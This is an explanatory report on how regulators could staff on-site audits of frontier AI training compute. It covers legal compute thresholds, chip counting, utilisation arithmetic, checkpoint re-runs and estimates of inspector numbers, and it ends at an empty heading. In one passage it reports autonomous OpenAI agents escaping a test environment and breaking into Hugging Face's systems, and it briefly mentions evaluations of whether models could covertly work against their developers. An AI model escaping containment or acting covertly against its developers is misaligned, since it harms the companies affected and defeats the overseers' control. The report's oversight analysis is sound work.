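# Staffing on-site audits of frontier AI training compute when qualified experts are scarce

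## What regulators must verify, and three ways to staff the work

An on-site audit of training compute checks how much computation a company used to train an AI model. Auditors work at a data centre or examine its records and equipment under supervision there. Laws in Europe and the United States now impose duties that depend on how much computation was used. They concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies build. Those companies also employ many of the people who would know how to check the figure, so a regulator that wants it checked has to decide whose experts to use.

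### Training compute as a legal measure

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, by running vast numbers of additions and multiplications on specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of those operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the work done, while chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calculates that an image model that used 200,000 hours of chip time on A100 processors took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Ten thousand of those chips working at the same rate would need about twelve weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, and more than two years to reach 10^26.

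Legislators worry about what a model can do, but a developer cannot know that for certain before the model exists. Developers can usually tell beforehand whether a training run will exceed a given compute threshold, because they allocate chips to it in advance. Compute also combines the size of the model and the quantity of its training data into one number. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that frontier training needs large clusters of chips, which outsiders can detect, and that governments can restrict access to chips in a way they cannot restrict access to an algorithm. Chip supply is also concentrated, with one manufacturer, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

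The Commission itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy for capability. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also notes that legal thresholds stay fixed while the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's main threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. If the threshold stays the same, inspection planners will face a growing number of declarations.

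### What crossing a threshold triggers

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU has two. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines and is only indicative. A model above it that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose model, and its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The law presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, but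 it must prove this, and the duties still apply while it makes the argument. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that these obligations still apply after the July 2026 amendments to the Act, which postponed others. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out two tiers of duties. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates,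 must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue figures, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois also adopted the 10^26 threshold, and from 2028 it will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers' safety practices, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. There is no federal equivalent. A recent executive order on frontier models created a voluntary regime and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute figure, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

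It is hard to establish from outside how many models exceed 10^26 operations of training compute. Carnegie Endowment (2025), discussing California's SB 53, cited outside analysts who put the number at a few. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, an undated explainer of the same statute, put it at none and described the threshold as several orders of magnitude out of reach. By July 2026 Mondaq counted a handful and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Brookings may have been wrong, but SB 53 does not require transparency reports to state training compute, so readers cannot look up the answer.

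### Who produces the figure, and who checks it

Under all of these laws, the developer calculates its own training compute. In the EU, a provider estimates the compute before the main run begins and tracks it afterwards. If the total will pass 10^25 FLOP, the provider sends the Commission a figure to two significant digits and describes its method. It may use any method that it believes accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, whether it counts chips and hours or works from the model's design. This margin is wide enough that a provider could pass the threshold and, in good faith, not notify the Commission. For example, it could calculate 8 × 10^24 FLOP when it had used 1.04 × 10^25.

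The provider also decides what belongs in the total, following the Commission's guidance. Operations spent generating private synthetic training data count, even when the developer discards most of the data. Failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers do not count. Two identical racks of chips can therefore run for the same number of hours and contribute different amounts to the legal figure. Inspectors cannot rely on chip counts alone. They need to do compute accounting, which means comparing what a set of chips could have computed with the uses declared for them, to see whether anything is missing.

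In the American states, the developer's judgement carries even more weight, because it determines whether the company considers itself covered by the law at all. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their "computing assumptions". This is sensible advice, and it also shows that the developer will hold the evidence.

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that any regulator routinely verifies training compute on site. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. The main change since then came in August, when the European Commission's AI Office gained powers to demand information, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).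 The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes written requests about safety and security in one group of cases and about copyright and training content in another, but mentions none about compute.

California has fewer ways to check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's brief, argues that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions to enforce the law. The legislature recognized part of the problem and required the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

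The nearest existing practice is the inspection of exported chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, can inspect a foreign data centre to see whether restricted chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe these visits as an established but costly method. Such a visit can confirm that the chips are present, but not what anyone trained on them.

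### Compute audits, safety audits and model tests

Much of what people called AI auditing in 2026 did not examine compute. In an audit of safety practices, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own published procedures, working mostly from documents and internal controls. The Illinois audits are of this type. In a model test, the tester measures what the finished system can do and mainly needs access to the model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. In a compute audit, the auditor checks how many operations went into training and whether the developer left any out, and needs access to the chips, the logs and the power records.

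*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates these tasks in a similar way. It treats checking that a model came from the training run its developer describes as one job, and evaluating the model as another. It treats undeclared computing as a further problem with two parts: accounting for all the use of known data centres, and making sure there are no hidden ones. The paper considers a treaty between suspicious states, which is a harder case than a domestic regulator faces, but the same division applies to both.

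The distinction matters because the other checks can depend on the compute figure. Illinois will require safety audits only of large frontier developers, a category limited to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer that understates its compute to below that threshold would avoid the audit, so no safety auditor would be there to notice the error. A safety auditor might miss it anyway. The Illinois law asks for expertise in frontier-model safety, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and someone can have that expertise without ever having read a computing cluster's logs.

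### Three ways to staff the checks

A regulator that conducts its own audits can draw staff from three sources. The export-control proposals of Avellar and Grunewald include an example of each, though these concern the location and sale of chips rather than training thresholds.

An authorised external auditor is a private or non-profit body that a regulator licenses, accredits or approves to carry out checks. For example, BIS might accredit a firm to visit data centres abroad and compare the chips' serial numbers with the agency's records, though no such accreditation system exists yet.

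A government inspector is a technical employee of a regulator or international inspectorate who carries out checks. Under this approach, a BIS officer would make the same visit. Some treaty proposals would use international staff. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes sending them to any site suspected of holding a large number of chips to confirm what is there.

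An industry nominee is a person or body that the inspected company puts forward and whose checks the regulator relies on. For example, an exporter's own compliance team might trace a sample of its shipments through invoices and bills of lading, and BIS would accept the result. Avellar and Grunewald would let any of the three check this paperwork, but they name only BIS and accredited auditors for the physical inspection of a data centre.

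An external auditor can be hard to distinguish from a nominee, because the difference depends on who chooses the person and whose approval is required. In Illinois, the developer will hire its own auditor, but the law sets the qualifications.

### Conflict of interest, competence and accountability

Three problems determine how well any of these arrangements works. One is conflict of interest, a financial, career or other tie that gives an inspector a reason to favour a particular finding. An auditor hoping for next year's contract has such a tie, as does a government engineer hoping for a job at an AI company.

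Competence is the ability to tell a true declaration from a false one using the evidence available at the site. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly set out dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who checked only for serial numbers would have found them. Faking the records of a training run is a different kind of deception, and catching it takes someone who knows what genuine records look like.

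Accountability concerns who answers for a wrong finding, to whom, and with what consequences. If a government inspector clears a false declaration, the regulator is plainly responsible, but if an accredited firm does, the firm can blame the records it received and the regulator can blame the firm. The technology coalition TechNet objected that the Illinois audits would have private actors making "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). This objection is weaker for compute audits, because a compute figure can be right or wrong, but deciding which operations counted as training still takes judgement.

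Qualified experts are too scarce for a regulator to bar everyone with a tie to the industry, hire from the rest and replace those who make mistakes. An inspector can judge whether the account of a training run is plausible only by knowing how many chips such runs normally use, how heavily the chips are used, how often they fail and how much experimenting comes first. People learn this mainly by doing it at the companies the laws cover, and anyone who knows enough to check a run could probably get a job running one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on SB 53, says the law relies on frontier companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise. The report's list of contributors gives some idea of how people move between policy work, industry and government. By publication, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic,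 one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports. These are mostly policy specialists, and changing jobs is not misconduct. Still, a strict rule against industry ties would exclude many of the people a regulator most needs, while a loose one would admit inspectors with a reason to be lenient.

More funding would solve only part of the staffing problem. Avellar and Grunewald favour private-sector help for BIS because they think even the $450 million requested for the agency in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close its resource gap. A regulator of training compute could have a comfortable budget and still struggle to find enough people who prefer inspecting training runs to working on them.

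## List the on-site checks and the skills each needs

An audit of training compute involves five checks: inspectors count the chips, confirm how they are connected, read the power and scheduling records, compare what the chips could have computed with what the company declared, and repeat small pieces of the declared training run. A competent data-centre technician could do most of the work in the first two checks, but the last two need someone who has trained large models. Security specialists are needed at several points to judge whether an instrument or identifier is trustworthy and to protect the company's secrets.

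The most detailed designs for these checks come from research on how rival states could verify an AI treaty. The researchers were proposing compute inspections rather than describing past ones. They planned for hostile states, so some of their precautions go further than a national audit would need.

### Counting and identifying the chips

The inspector starts with the company's inventory, which lists the number, models and locations of its AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the basic procedure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Operators declare their chips to a central registry and update it whenever a chip changes hands or location. Inspectors then visit to confirm that a random sample of the declared chips is present, and security cameras can monitor the site between visits. Scher and Thiergart think such a registry could be ready in under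 a year, since it depends more on access to the buildings than on new technology.

Each chip needs a reliable identifier, because two chips of the same model are otherwise interchangeable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), an Oxford study of possible AI treaties, discusses two kinds. The first is a secret cryptographic key, such as those in Nvidia's H100 chips, which could let each chip prove its identity electronically, although it is unclear how well such keys resist tampering. The second is a patch of adhesive glitter, which an inspector photographs on one visit and checks against the photograph on the next. A technician can compare the patch with the photograph, but deciding whether to trust a cryptographic key requires a specialist in hardware security.

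An accurate chip count lets the regulator calculate the most computation that the site could have performed, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time available. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes among data-centre inspectors' checks the site's computing power, meaning the operations its chips could perform each second, and whether the chips are approved models. Baker and colleagues suggest checking peak speed by comparing the chips with known reference chips, in case a state and its chip maker are colluding. A domestic regulator could probably rely on the manufacturer's specifications.

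The count does not show how the company used the chips. It may also cover only part of a training run, since companies can spread training across several buildings or rent chips from several cloud providers.

### Connections and layout

Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips that must continually exchange results, so the wiring limits which chips could have worked on the same run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with very fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. If the slow link can carry text but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training, the group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a larger training run. An inspector who confirmed that arrangement could leave those chips out of the total available for frontier training.

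To check the layout, an inspector compares the building with its plans and traces the cables between racks. Harack and colleagues note that arms-control inspectors have established methods for confirming that buildings and equipment match a declaration, and that operators can add tamper-evident seals and monitoring at the doors without exposing anything sensitive. A technician who knows data-centre networks could do this work, with a security specialist to choose and examine the seals. Confirming the connections on a plan is easier than ruling out any others, which requires searching the whole site.

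Inspectors also cannot tell from a cable what data has passed through it. To find out, a regulator would have to install network taps, devices that copy some of the traffic between machines. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Taps would have to record samples instead, and Baker and colleagues say nobody has worked out how to tell from such samples whether a cluster ran only the declared code. Taps could also expose the company's data, so security specialists on both sides would have to examine them first. Taps are still a research project, so inspectors should not plan on using them yet.

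Harack and colleagues find three feasible uses for human inspectors:

- confirming that all the hardware in a data centre complies with the rules;
- reinspecting small parts of it, either after the operator has carried out maintenance or when the verifier demands a visit;
- making random visits for any checks of chip activity that are only possible on the spot.

They consider frequent full inspections infeasible because there are millions of AI chips, and inspecting even one data centre in detail might be a substantial task.

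They also expect a hardware visit to reveal few secrets. An inspector without instruments can see the building layout, equipment and cabling, which the visit is meant to check, but not the model or its training data. For comparison, they point to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited far more sensitive sites after long negotiations over what they could see. This is a good argument for letting inspectors see the hardware, although a company might still regard its network design as a commercial secret. It doesn't apply to the remaining checks, which require access to records, code and sometimes the model itself.

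### Power and scheduler records

A scheduler is software that assigns computing jobs to chips. Its records show which chips each job used and for how long. Cloud companies keep similar information for billing, usually in chip-hours (one chip used for one hour). Ansari rates these billing and usage records as the most immediately available way to monitor compute, since providers already collect them. They can also include chip type, network arrangement and power draw. Their main weakness is that each provider records only its own machines, so the regulator has to combine records from several providers and from any chips the developer owns.

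Electricity meters provide a second measure of chip-hours that does not rely on the scheduler. Baker and colleagues suggest putting them on the units that supply power to the servers. A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper, but the inspector would have to estimate and subtract the electricity used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. Metering every chip separately would be more accurate but might require changes to the server design.

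Power readings show that chips were busy much better than they show what the chips were doing. Wasil and colleagues think that a site's energy use can be converted into a reasonable estimate of its FLOP, but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Ansari reports that software using power, network and chip-activity data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Harack and colleagues say that even detailed power data cannot yet reliably show what kind of work is running. These claims differ partly because the 95% figure combines several kinds of data and applies to cooperative cloud providers. Even software that correctly labelled every job as training or not training would not show how many operations went into one particular model, which a regulator needs to know to enforce a compute threshold.

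A technician can read the meters and export the scheduler's records, but interpreting them is harder. A training run lasting several months may appear as hundreds of separate jobs, with restarts after equipment failures and short tests in between. Someone who has run such jobs has to decide which ones belong to the declared model and which to exclude under the European Commission's guidance, such as failed experiments.

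### Compute accounting

Compute accounting combines the earlier checks. The inspector subtracts the declared uses from the chips' capacity and asks the company to explain any large remainder. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of it the declared uses account for, the less could have gone to anything else.

Chips never run at their full advertised speed for a whole training run, because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and they stop when equipment fails. The average fraction of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation, and the total compute depends directly on it.

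Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the calculation is:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

This is well above the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and Illinois. At 20% utilisation the total is about 8.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and it crosses the threshold at about 23%. Even if a technician confirmed the number of chips, their model and the dates, the regulator would still need to know the utilisation to tell whether the law applied.

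The European threshold of 10^25 is much easier to check in this case, because the same cluster would exceed it at any utilisation above about 2.3%. An inspector could confirm this from the chip count and the scheduler's records. A regulator can therefore save its experts for declarations that fall fairly close to a threshold.

Judging utilisation takes experience because the normal range is wide. Baker and colleagues report that it can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software, and that developers commonly reach about 50% in training. A declared figure of 20% would deserve questions but could well be true, since the company might have used an unusual model design, suffered repeated failures, or split the work between buildings with a slow connection. Someone who has run large jobs can look at how the company divided the model among its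 chips, read the failure logs and judge whether 20% is believable.

Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the accounting. In the first, the inspector counts the available chip-hours and calculates how many the declared work should have taken if done efficiently. The cluster in the example supplies 120 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the company declares 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the inspector believes a competent team would have achieved 40% utilisation, the declared run should have needed only 60 million chip-hours. The company may have used the other 60 million for something else, or it may have trained its model inefficiently.

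Baker and colleagues recognise that this method can raise false alarms about honest companies. One of their remedies is for the verifier to help the company reach the expected efficiency. That would require inspectors at least as good at running training jobs as the people they inspect, and a regulator is unlikely to have many.

The second method estimates operations from electricity use. The inspector multiplies the chips' power draw by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. This ratio changes with the kind of arithmetic, the amount of data moved to and from memory, temperature and clock speed, so the inspector needs a model of how the particular workload behaves on the particular chip. In the third method, the inspector compares power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Finding that pattern may require running similar work on similar chips.

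All three methods have a margin of error, and Baker and colleagues think this kind of outside measurement best suits cases where a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much. Counters built into the chips could eventually be more accurate. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for FLOP and memory use, but they were designed for debugging, not regulation. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough to be useful, so inspectors will have to estimate utilisation until then.

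### Why repeated operations complicate the count

Even an exact count of every operation would not determine the legal figure, because chips often do the same arithmetic twice during training. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes data, and a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing and retrieving all of them can be slow, so developers often discard some and have the chips recalculate them.

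Baker and colleagues distinguish between model FLOP, which count each distinct operation once, and hardware FLOP, which also count repeated operations. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a training step without repetition takes about as much as three forward passes. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the step takes about as much as four, and hardware FLOP exceed model FLOP by about a third.

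In the example above, suppose a counter showed the chips working at 30% of their peak speed, including repeated operations. The total would be about 1.3 × 10^26 hardware FLOP. If the software repeated every forward pass, only three-quarters of those operations would be distinct, and the total would be about 9.7 × 10^25 model FLOP. The run would therefore exceed 10^26 FLOP only if the regulator counted the repeated operations.

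Developers can arrive at either figure in good faith. A company that multiplies the number of chips by hours and measured activity may include repeated work, while one that calculates from the model's design will leave it out. The inspector has to find out which method the company used, then read the training code to see how much work it repeats. This needs an engineer who has configured training software, because developers adjust the amount of repetition for each run.

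### Re-running pieces of the declared workload

The accounting depends on the company describing its declared jobs correctly, which an inspector can test by repeating small parts of them. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model partway through training. The inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, runs the declared code and data from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one. A close match is good evidence that the company has described this part of the run accurately. The inspector can also measure how many operations the segment took, which gives a firmer basis for calculating the declared total.

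The two results may not match exactly even when the company is honest, because computers round numbers and chips working in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Baker and colleagues say that, in some training experiments, this variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration. An inspector still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable on the company's hardware and software.

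Re-running a sample cannot show whether the company also did other work on the same chips, so it does not replace compute accounting. A matching segment also does not conclusively prove that the whole run happened as described, so Baker and colleagues propose additional tests. For instance, an inspector could confirm that the company fed in its training data in a random order, and that each checkpoint shows signs of learning from the data just processed. Researchers have tried these tests only in limited experiments. The random-order requirement also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes. California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so part of the legal total may be harder to verify this way.

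This check needs more equipment than any of the others. Re-running one-thousandth of the 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP example would take 500 of the same chips about ten days at the same utilisation. It also needs the developer's code, data and checkpoints, which are among its most valuable property. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate cluster that the verifier supplies and operates, while the inspected party controls what information leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. A domestic regulator might manage with supervised access to the company's own chips, but it would be relying on equipment it did not control. Either way, the check needs an experienced training engineer to run it and a security specialist to protect the developer's material.

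### Four levels of assurance

A regulator may not need every check in every case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The paper is about safety and security audits, but it includes a company's use of computing power among the things auditors should examine.

| Level | Time and access | Evidence about compute | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
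|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | The company's own statements about training | Achievable, with early pilots completed |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; internal records and interviews across the company | Records of how the company allocated compute, and samples of training logs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Detailed compute accounting, able to detect major undisclosed runs | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
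| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams and short-notice visits to facilities | Tamper-evident records and physical tests of hardware, able to detect even fairly small hidden runs | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They very tentatively estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They said that compute accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust, so a company could pass such an audit without anyone having checked its training compute.

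Compute audits can start before 2027. AAL-3 requires compute accounting together with full access to the company's models, decisions and internal communications about safety, but a regulator that only wants to check a compute figure needs much less. It can count chips and read existing records now, ask an expert about utilisation in close cases, and accept a wider margin of error.

The studies behind these estimates are less independent than their number suggests. Miles Brundage co-wrote the assurance-level proposal, the Oxford study and the paper by Baker and colleagues, and Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford study. Any agreement between these studies about what is feasible partly reflects the views of the same people, and real inspections would be better evidence.

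### Access and equipment

For the five checks, inspectors need the chip inventory, network plans, meter readings, scheduler records, training code, and a selection of checkpoints with the data used between them. Above all, they need to talk to the engineers who ran the job, because inspectors will not be able to explain every gap and restart from the records alone. Brundage and colleagues recommend that safety auditors be able to interview staff and have tools for searching logs, enough computing power to repeat tests, and technical help from the company, all of which a compute inspector would also need.

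Some of this material is too sensitive to take off site. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and showing the most sensitive documents to only a few members of the team. They also suggest that auditors draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Baker and colleagues propose a procedure for power meters that borrows from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would read the meters on site while the owner watches, and the owner could open a random sample to check that they only measure power.

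Extra resources can sometimes make up for limited access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested this for audits of finished models. Asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than seeing the model's internal workings when estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive when trying to detect whether a developer had reported a model's answers honestly. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment for compute audits. An additional power meter might partly compensate for poor scheduler records, but an inspector could not re-run a training segment without the code and data, even with more computing power.

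Goyal and colleagues also describe how little access an outside investigation can get. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A compute inspector working under such terms might confirm the number of chips, but would need permission to investigate further if the scheduler's records showed 10,000 of them busy for a month on an undeclared job.

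## Estimate how many inspectors are needed and how many exist

A regulator can estimate how many inspectors its list of checks requires by counting working days. It has to decide how many visits to make each year and how many people to send, then estimate how long each visit takes, including preparation and writing up, and how many days a year an inspector can spend on visits. No regulator appears to have published such figures for compute audits, so the example here uses invented ones.

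### From visits to staff

Suppose a regulator oversees 20 sites and makes 50 visits a year, two or three to each. Every visit takes a team of four, and each member spends 15 working days on it. The total is 50 × 4 × 15, or 3,000 person-days. Each inspector has 180 days a year for visits after leave, training and office work, so the regulator needs 3,000 ÷ 180, or about 17 inspectors.

Most of the 17 could be data centre technicians, whom a regulator could probably recruit easily. Specialists are harder to find. If every team must include an engineer who has trained large models, 50 visits at 15 days each would take 750 days of these engineers' time, or just over four engineers. If every team also needs a hardware-security specialist, the regulator needs just over four of those too. If training engineers joined only the visits concerning declarations close to a threshold, and there were 20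 such visits, two engineers would be enough.

Resignations easily disrupt such a small group. Suppose the regulator rounds up and hires five training engineers, who can cover 60 visits a year. If one resigns and the regulator takes nine months to find a replacement, it loses nine visits and can cover 51. If two resign in the same year, it can cover only 42, and eight of the 50 planned visits go ahead without an engineer or don't happen.

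The table shows the effect of steady turnover and of urgent visits, which a regulator might have to make after a whistleblower's report. The assumptions are that a quarter of the staff leave each year and that each post is then empty or held by a trainee for six months. On average, an eighth of the posts therefore contribute nothing to visits.

| Case | Person-days a year | Inspectors | Specialist days a year | Specialists |
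|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 planned visits | 3,000 | 16.7 | 750 | 4.2 |
| With turnover | 3,000 | 19.0 | 750 | 4.8 |
| With 10 urgent visits | 3,600 | 20.0 | 900 | 5.0 |
| With both | 3,600 | 22.9 | 900 | 5.7 |

These averages understate how hard it is to staff urgent visits, because a specialist has to be free at the right moment. Five engineers who cover 50 visits are busy on 83% of the days they have for visits. If visits fell at random, all five would be busy at once about 40% of the time. Seven engineers covering the same visits would all be busy less than 3% of the time. A regulator can lower these odds by staggering its planned visits, but it still needs some spare capacity or an agreement to borrow people.

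Doubling the assumed 15 days doubles every figure in the table. Some recent evaluations inside AI companies were much longer, although they concerned safety rather than compute. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers. If each of them spends 15 days a month on the assessment, the total is 360 person-days, six times that of the invented visit. A compute audit has a much narrower scope, but a regulator should still expect its first few to overrun.

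### How many items to check

Inspectors can save time during a visit by checking a random sample of chips or records. Suppose a share f of the items at a site break the rules, and the inspector picks n items independently and at random. The chance of picking at least one bad item is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Here (1 − f) is the chance that any one item is in order, and the inspector misses the violation only if all n sampled items are. If 1% of the items are bad, 299 samples give a 95% chance of finding one. If 5% are bad, 59 samples are enough, but if only 0.1% are bad, the inspector needs 2,995. The size of the site makes little difference, so 299 samples work about as well among 100,000 chips as among 10,000.

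A technician might check 299 serial numbers in a day or two. Checking 299 entries in the scheduler's records takes longer, because an engineer has to judge whether each job belongs to the declared model. At ten minutes each, this would take about 50 hours, nearly half of the 15-day visit. Checking 59 entries would take about ten hours. The extra work needed to catch small violations therefore falls mostly on specialists.

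The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad item they examine. If they recognise only half, they need 598 samples instead of 299 for the same 95% chance, so using less skilled inspectors can double the work.

Inspectors are also more likely to find a large hidden training run if they sample chip-hours instead of jobs. Such a run might be one of 10,000 jobs in the scheduler's records but use 5% of the site's chip-hours. An inspector who checked 59 random jobs would almost certainly miss it, but would have a 95% chance of finding it by picking 59 random chip-hours and checking which job each belonged to. Neither method would find chips that the company had left off its inventory.

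### Shavit's estimate for AI chips

This method of estimating the number of compute inspectors comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify compliance with domestic rules and treaties on AI training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model the chip was working on, along with a short digital fingerprint of that snapshot. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The company would have to account for each fingerprint by producing records of the training run behind it. Inspectors would need to find only one chip from a forbidden run to expose that run.

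In the simplest case, where inspectors want to catch a run within the time it takes to complete, Shavit's formula for the share of chips carrying evidence is:

f = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−kT))

H is the run's training compute, a is the number of FLOP a chip can perform per day, T is the run's length in days, C is the number of chips the company owns, and k is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day. The first part of the formula is the smallest share of the company's chips that could complete the run in time. The second part is the chance that one of those chips saved at least one snapshot. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − f) samples, which is the earlier sampling formula rearranged.

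Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and does a training run of about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. The run needs about 115,000 chip-days at full speed, so it must use at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the company's chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will have saved one by the end, so f, the share of the company's chips that have saved a snapshot from the run, is about 3.6%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need to examine about 63 chips a month. Shavit puts the yearly total at 771. The company could try to hide the run by using fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then have more chances to sample each chip, and Shavit calculates that this would improve the company's odds of avoiding detection by less than 5%.

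Shavit then applied the method to a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere, again with 90% probability and within 30 days, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If an inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, the world would need about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies nuclear treaties, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

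The rate of 1,000 chips a year is an assumption, and halving it would double the number of inspectors needed. The threshold matters even more. At the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 23 inspectors, because a larger run occupies more chips and is easier to find. The number of inspectors would also rise in proportion to the number of chips in the world.

Shavit's total also omits the people who check the training records behind the fingerprints, a job that needs more expertise than examining chips. The 90% probability applies only to runs at least twice as large as the threshold. The design depends on logging software that today's chips don't have, and Shavit warns that many older chips may be impossible to upgrade.

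### Cameras, seals and automatic records

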